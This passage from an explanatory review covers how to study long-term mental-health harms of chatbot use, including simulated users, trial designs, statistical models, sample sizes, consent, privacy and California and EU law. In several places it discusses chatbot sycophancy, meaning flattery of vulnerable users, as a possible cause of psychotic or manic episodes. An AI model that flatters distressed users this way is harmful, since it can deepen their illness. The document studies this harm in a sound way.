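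Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients and rated their authenticity at an average of 4.60 out of 5. The patients scored 3.87 for staying in role, below the best rival system's 4.47. Li and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour that fits a network does not prove that real people work that way. In their tests using the simulated users with long preloaded histories, Claude Opus 4.5 was safer than GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro. Nicholls and colleagues had found the same with a researcher playing the user, which gives some support to using simulations to rank chatbots.

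Simulated users often make conversations too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that 1.0% of the messages GPT-4o wrote as a customer were short, compared with 15.3% of real customers' messages. The simulated customers were also more polite and gave more information. *TRACER* (2026) reports that real customers make typing errors, reveal facts gradually and sometimes refuse to cooperate. If people in distress behave like these customers, a simulated user who explains every symptom in full sentences will make a chatbot look safer than it is. Instructing the simulated user to provoke failures could have the opposite effect, so it is hard to tell whether a given test overstates or understates a chatbot's safety.

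A single believable conversation is also weak evidence of realism, because simulated users can each be plausible but far too alike as a group. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) therefore gives simulated users the same tasks as real people in about 1,000 recorded conversations and compares the two groups' behaviour on eight dimensions. Testers could do something similar with donated chats from vulnerable users, though few such collections exist.

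Even simulated users who match real people on all these measures might not respond as people would to a change in the chatbot. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this with data from 59,508 people in 62 countries in an experiment on climate change messages. Three small language models predicted each person's answers almost as well as simple statistical methods, but their estimates of how much the messages changed those answers were about twice as far off as those from the simple methods. Across countries, accuracy on the answers correlated at only 0.10 with accuracy on the effects. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases.

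The simulated people were also too consistent. Belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with taking action in the human data, but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers. A simulated user who writes that the chatbot understands him better than his friends do may therefore be more likely to cancel dinner with them than a real person who writes the same thing.

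## How can real users be followed, and how many are needed?

Researchers cannot learn from simulated users what months of chatbot use do to a person, so they also have to follow real people. The right study design depends on what they want to find out.

Researchers need random assignment to find out whether a chatbot causes a change. They can give people different versions of a chatbot, as Kirk and colleagues did, or ask some existing users to stop, as Zhao and colleagues did. Zhao and colleagues expect withdrawal trials to become more necessary because soon few people will never have used AI. They asked the comparison group to give up AI for a day, hoping to limit dropouts and discourage people from giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

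Measurement should continue after a trial ends. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' trial, the people who had gone longer without AI felt more competent and more in control of their choices than the comparison group. The groups had not differed significantly on either measure on the trial's last day.

To see how one person changes, researchers can use short, frequent surveys. Zhao and colleagues sent 11 daily ones, asking about mood, work, time spent socialising and the number of people met. A simple model of such data is

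symptoms today = *a* + *b* × (today's use − the person's usual use) + *c* × the person's usual use

Here *c* compares heavy users with light users, so selection can distort it. *b* compares a person's heavier days with their lighter days, so lasting differences between people do not affect it. If *b* grew over six months, an extra hour of use would go with a larger rise in symptoms than before, as expected under sensitization. A bad day at work could still raise both use and symptoms, so researchers should also check whether use on one night predicts symptoms the next day.

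Surveys are poorly suited to severe outcomes, because people in a crisis stop answering them. Morrin and colleagues want to track these outcomes by linking donated transcripts to health records that show hospital admissions, detentions under mental health law, changes of medication and self-harm. Ideally, researchers would recruit thousands of ordinary users before any of them fell ill, so that they could compare those who later did with those who stayed well.

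### Studying people who have already been ill

Rechallenge is the most direct test of sensitization, and it is acceptable in healthy volunteers when the outcome is mild, such as how much they enjoy praise. Researchers should not deliberately re-expose anyone who has had a psychotic, manic or suicidal episode linked to a chatbot. Re-exposure could cause another episode and, if the kindling hypothesis is right, leave the person more vulnerable to further ones. Consent is not enough protection, because people who still half believe that the chatbot is waiting for them may be the most eager to volunteer.

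Morrin and colleagues suggest that patients and donors could form a pool for low-risk studies, including supervised experiments with different levels of sycophancy. Such an experiment would be hard to justify if it gave a recovered patient a more flattering chatbot than the one they already used, but easier if every version were safer than that one.

Many patients will go back to chatbots anyway, as Ms A did. Researchers can invite patients to join a study when they leave hospital, record their chatbot use with permission, and see what happens to those who resume. They could also offer extra protection to some patients, chosen at random, such as switching memory off or alerting a relative the patient chooses. Nobody would be asked to use a chatbot more than they already choose to.

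The analysis has to count each month as use or non-use according to what the patient was doing at the time. Suppose every patient has a 5% chance of relapse each month, whether or not they use a chatbot. About 26% will relapse within six months. Anyone counted as resuming chatbot use in month seven must have gone those six months without a relapse. If researchers counted that person's whole year as chatbot use, resuming would seem to prevent relapse. The first six months should be counted as non-use.

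### Does each episode make chatbot use more dangerous?

A *recurrent-event model* uses all of a person's episodes, not just the first. Researchers could add chatbot use to the frailty model from the Danish studies of mood disorders, which would make the hazard of another episode

*z* × *h* × *g*<sup>*k*</sup> × *e*<sup>(*β* + *δk*)*x*</sup>

where *k* is still the number of earlier episodes and *x* is recent chatbot use in hours a day. *β* is the effect of use in someone with no earlier episodes, and *δ* is the change in that effect with each episode.

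If *e*<sup>*β*</sup> and *e*<sup>*δ*</sup> are both 1.1, an extra hour a day raises the hazard by 10% in someone who has never had an episode, by 21% after one episode and by 33% after two. If *δ* is zero, people with a history may still be at higher risk, but an extra hour of chatbot use a day multiplies everyone's risk by the same factor. Estimating *δ* requires many people with at least two episodes and good records of their use before each. No published collection comes close to providing these data.

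### Recent use and distant use

Total hours of use are a crude measure of exposure, because an hour last night may matter more than an hour in spring. A *weighted cumulative exposure* model gives each hour a weight that depends on how long ago it was:

*W*(*t*) = Σ *w*(*t* − *s*) × *x*(*s*)

Here *x*(*s*) is the number of hours in week *s*, *w* is the weight for use that long ago, and the sum runs over all weeks up to the present one. Researchers estimate the weights from the data by finding the curve that best predicts who becomes ill and when.

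The invented example below has three users who each spent 40 hours with a chatbot over eight weeks. In the first column of scores, each hour in the last two weeks has a weight of 1 and each earlier hour has a weight of 0. In the second, these weights are 0.625 and 0.125, respectively. In the third, every hour has a weight of 0.25.

| Pattern of use | Only the last two weeks count | The last two weeks count most | All weeks count equally |
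|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours every week | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Nothing for six weeks, then 20 hours a week | 40 | 25 | 10 |
| 20 hours a week for two weeks, then nothing | 0 | 5 | 10 |

If people with the second pattern fell ill far more often than the others, the best curve would peak at recent use. If people with the third pattern were still at higher risk six weeks after stopping, the curve would have a long tail, which would be evidence of cumulative harm. A negative weight for distant use would suggest that people had become used to the chatbot.

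A long tail is not evidence of sensitization, because in this model an hour adds the same amount to *W* whatever came before it. To test for sensitization, researchers can measure recent use (*R*) and distant use (*D*) separately and let them interact:

log-hazard = *a* + *b* × *R* + *c* × *D* + *d* × *R* × *D*

A positive *c* means that older use still affects risk, and a positive *d* means that the same recent use is more dangerous after a long history of use.

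Most people's habits are steady, so heavy users in spring are usually heavy users in autumn. The model then cannot separate the harm caused by use in each period. The most informative data come from people whose use changes sharply, ideally for a reason unrelated to their health, such as a new job that bans chatbots.

### When distress is both a cause and a result

Suppose heavy chatbot use in March leads to distress in April, which leads to heavier use in May and a crisis in June. Ordinary regression can't reliably estimate the effect of use over these months. If researchers adjust for the April distress, they remove part of the effect of the March use. If they don't, they may blame the May use for a crisis that the distress would have caused anyway.

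A *marginal structural model* avoids them by reweighting people instead of adjusting for distress. Each person gets a weight of

1 ÷ (probability of the use they actually had, given their earlier use and distress)

and the weights for successive weeks multiply together. In the reweighted group, distress no longer predicts who uses the chatbot heavily.

Imagine 1,000 distressed people, 800 of whom use a chatbot heavily in a given week, and 1,000 calm people, 200 of whom do. The chatbot is harmless. Distressed people have a 10% chance of a crisis that week and calm people a 1% chance, however much they use it. There will be about 82 crises among the 1,000 heavy users and 28 among the 1,000 light users, so heavy use will appear to nearly triple the risk.

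The 800 distressed heavy users get a weight of 1.25 and the 200 distressed light users a weight of 5, so each group counts as 1,000 people. Among calm users the weights are reversed, with 5 for heavy users and 1.25 for light users. After weighting, both heavy and light users have a crisis rate of 5.5%.

The method works only if researchers measure distress often enough to catch it before use changes, which is another reason to keep surveys short. It cannot correct for anything they don't measure, such as drug use or lost sleep. Its estimates also become unstable when some patterns of use are rare. Someone who had a 20% chance of light use each week, and used the chatbot lightly five weeks in a row, would count as 3,125 people. Researchers can reduce this problem by replacing the 1 in the formula with the probability given earlier use alone. But if almost every distressed person uses the chatbot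 heavily, there are too few distressed light users to compare them with.

### Looking for a trigger

A *case-crossover* study tests whether people were doing something unusual just before they fell ill. It includes only people who had an episode of illness, and compares each person's chatbot use in, say, the 48 hours before it began with their use on the same days of the week four weeks earlier. Genes, personality and long-standing loneliness are the same in both periods, so they cannot explain a difference.

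Suppose that, of 200 patients, 60 had an all-night session just before the episode but not in the earlier period, and 20 had one only in the earlier period. The other 120 had one in both periods or neither, so they don't affect the odds ratio. The odds ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 to 5.0.

This design cannot detect slow harm. A man who talked to a chatbot for six hours every day for a year would have the same amount of use in both periods, even if that use had made him ill.

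It could, however, test for sensitization if enough patients had more than one episode. Researchers would calculate the odds ratio for short, ordinary sessions separately for first episodes and later ones. Stress sensitization predicts a larger ratio for later episodes.

The case-crossover result is most useful alongside the weighted-exposure curve, because the case-crossover method is used to find triggers, while the curve can also show effects of use from months ago.

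| Weighted-exposure curve | Use just before an episode | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the last few days count | Higher than usual | Acute risk, which adds up only through repetition |
| Distant use counts and the last few days add little | No different | Cumulative risk with no clear trigger |
| Recent and distant use both count | Higher than usual | A long history raises the risk and a recent session sets off the episode |
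| Only the last few weeks count | No different | An effect that takes longer than 48 hours, or one that reflects differences between people |

Reverse causation could distort both results in the same way, so agreement between them would not rule it out. Researchers should therefore count back from the first symptoms that relatives noticed, not from the admission. They could also study service outages and model changes, which alter people's use for reasons unrelated to their mood.

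### How many people does a trial need?

Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference that does not exist, using a two-sided test, and want an 80% chance, or *power*, of finding one that does. Together, these choices give a factor of (1.960 + 0.842)<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.85. To detect a difference of *d* standard deviations (SD) between two equal groups, each group needs

*n* = 2 × 7.85 ÷ *d*<sup>2</sup>

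To detect a difference between two event rates, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, each group needs

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] ÷ (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.3 SD | 175 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 |
| A rise from 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |
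| A rise from 0.01% to 0.02% | 235,000 |

A trial of a few thousand people can therefore detect a small average change in loneliness, but not a doubling in the rate of a rare crisis. Even with 23,500 people per group, researchers would expect only about 24 crises in one group and 47 in the other. The rate in the last row is close to the rate of recorded harm among the Vanderbilt patients.

Recruitment on this scale would be difficult. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people to find 625 participants. At that rate, researchers running a withdrawal trial with 23,500 people per group would have to screen about 600,000 people. They would also have to pay participants roughly $3 million in total.

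Adjusting for each person's starting score reduces the number of people needed. If scores at the beginning and end of the trial have a correlation of 0.75, the number falls from 1,570 to about 690. Lapses increase the number needed. Among people who finished Zhao and colleagues' trial, 81% of the two-week group gave up AI completely, compared with 92% of the one-day group. If the 19% of the two-week group who lapsed had got no benefit, the trial would have needed about 50% more people.

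Testing for sensitization takes even more people, because researchers have to detect a change in an effect. Suppose they randomly assign people to a long or short history with a chatbot, and then to a flattering or neutral final session. To detect a 0.1 SD difference in the effect of flattery between people with long and short histories, they need 3,140 people in each of the four groups, or 12,560 in total. That is four times as many as they would need to detect an effect of 0.1 SD in a simple two-group trial.

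Zhao and colleagues planned their trial to detect an effect of 0.3 SD on loneliness and found one of 0.10 SD. They could detect it partly because they measured loneliness five times. But a significant effect much smaller than the one a trial was designed to detect may well be an overestimate, since a slightly smaller result would not have been significant.

A case-crossover study needs far fewer people because all of them have been ill. To detect a doubling of the odds, it needs about 68 patients whose use differed between the two periods. If 30% of patients fit that description, 230 would be enough, but the study would address only the question about triggers.

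### Monitoring after release

Only chatbot companies and health services already have data on enough people to study the rarest harms, so much of this work has to happen after a chatbot is released. Software companies often introduce features in stages, so a chatbot company could switch on cross-session memory for a randomly chosen group three months before everyone else and compare the two groups. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates imply about 800 million weekly users, so a trial with 47,000 people would involve about 1 in 17,000 of them.

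The company could count signs of crisis in users' messages, but memory might change what people write. It would be safer to ask participants for permission to check their health records as well. Mitchell and colleagues point out that companies hold most of the natural long-term data and outside researchers cannot access it, so an independent group should be able to check the results.

Without random assignment, researchers can compare the number of severe episodes with the number they would expect. If 10,000 users should have about 10 severe episodes in a year and 20 occur, the probability of seeing 20 or more by chance is about 0.3%. That would justify investigating, but not concluding that the chatbot was responsible. The expected number has to come from similar people, because chatbot users may be younger or lonelier than the general population.

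### When should a study stop?

A study of possible harm needs rules for when to stop one person's participation and when to stop the whole trial. Besides providing the button for reporting harm, Kirk and colleagues held weekly debriefings and gave participants information about relationships with AI at the end. These precautions are sensible for the general public, but someone who is becoming manic may feel wonderful and see no reason to press a button. Researchers should also decide in advance which warning signs will lead a clinician to contact a participant, such as two nights with less than four hours' sleep, a plan for suicide, or a sharp rise in certainty about an unusual belief.

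A good safety rule will prevent some of the severe outcomes that the trial is meant to measure. Researchers should therefore count reaching the limit at which clinicians step in as an outcome in its own right. Otherwise, a chatbot that pushed many people to that limit could appear harmless because the clinicians stepped in on time.

An independent committee should review the trial's overall results at planned intervals. If it checked five times and stopped whenever a difference was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, it would have about a 14% chance of stopping a trial of a harmless chatbot. A common solution is to require much stronger evidence at the early checks. For severe harm, the committee may reasonably accept more false alarms, because wrongly continuing the trial could do more harm than wrongly stopping it.

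### Dropouts, consent and privacy

Even a low dropout rate can hide rare harm. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 91% of those who began the month of conversations reached the final session, and the dropout rate did not differ between versions of the chatbot. That retention is excellent for a study of average wellbeing, but a group of 23,500 that lost 9% of its members would be missing about 2,100 people. If the group's risk of a crisis had doubled, there would be about 24 extra crises, and all of them could be among the missing people. Researchers can limit this problem by asking participants at the start for permission to consult their health records even if they later stop replying.

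A single consent form is not enough for a year-long study, because someone who joins to discuss recipes may later write about a divorce. Mitchell and colleagues recommend *dynamic consent*, in which participants can review and change their permission during the study. People at risk of psychosis could also say in advance whom the researchers should contact if they became too ill to decide. Chats also contain details about friends and relatives who never agreed to take part.

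Morrin and colleagues propose collecting as little data as possible, removing names, storing identifying details separately and letting approved researchers use the data only in a secure environment. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest *local differential privacy*, which adds random noise to each person's data before it leaves their device. In a simple version, a participant asked about a crisis tosses a coin, answers truthfully if it lands heads, and otherwise gives a random yes or no.

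This protects people well but would make rare harm almost impossible to detect. A true rate of 0.1% would lead 25.05% of people to answer yes, and a true rate of 0.2% would lead 25.10% to do so. Telling these apart would take nearly 12 million people per group instead of 23,500. Secure storage with strict access controls is therefore more practical for severe outcomes.

### What does the law require?

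California's first law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect in January 2026. It defines these chatbots partly by their ability to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that the definition probably also covers some general-purpose chatbots.

Although the definition covers many sessions, most of the duties concern a single message or session. Companies must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable user might think otherwise, and must refer people who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If they know that a user is a minor, they must suggest a break at least every three hours during continuing use. They would not have to give this reminder to a teenager who talks to a chatbot for two hours every night.

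From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The reports will count referrals rather than people, so they will not help distinguish repeated risk from cumulative harm. The law also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it does not require companies to measure ideation in the same person over time.

A second California law, Adam's Law, goes further for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026, and most of its duties begin in July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets three relevant defaults for users under 18 that only a parent can change: memory of earlier conversations is off, sessions last at most an hour, and total use is limited to two hours a day. However, a company may turn memory on by default for users aged 16 or 17, but only if it has controls to stop memory from weakening its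 safety measures.

These rules apply beyond a single conversation, and the rule on memory addresses the problem that tests such as PS-Bench found. But the time limits restrict use on any one day regardless of a child's history, so a child could still spend 730 hours a year with a chatbot.

Adam's Law also requires companies to assess the risk of severe psychological harm to children before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot. They have to describe their tests and, if they used only public benchmarks, explain why, but the law does not require tests over many sessions. An earlier version of the bill would have required an assessment every year, according to legislative summaries that CalMatters (2026) published. The final law requires one only before a release, although larger companies will also need an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that.

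Adam's Law does little for adults unless a company chooses to apply the protections to everyone instead of determining users' ages. It also appears to leave a gap for children, because it removes the older duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder, in January 2027, six months before most of the new duties begin.

The European Union's AI Act bans systems that manipulate people, or exploit their vulnerabilities, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban on manipulation can apply even if the company did not intend the effect. One of the act's recitals, which help interpret the law but impose no duties, mentions "harms that may be accumulated over time", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines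 on Prohibited AI Practices* lists cumulative effects among the factors that help decide whether harm is significant.

A slow harm could therefore fall under the ban, but only if it came from manipulation or exploitation. Someone who gradually stopped asking friends for help because a chatbot gave good answers would probably not be covered. The ban also does not specify how companies should look for harm.

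Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

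ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that need particular attention under the code of practice, and monitoring after release as one method for analysing them. Companies must also track and report serious incidents, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Monitoring could include following consenting users for a year, but a company could also rely mainly on feedback and incident reports, which would be more likely to reveal a sudden crisis than a gradual withdrawal from other people.
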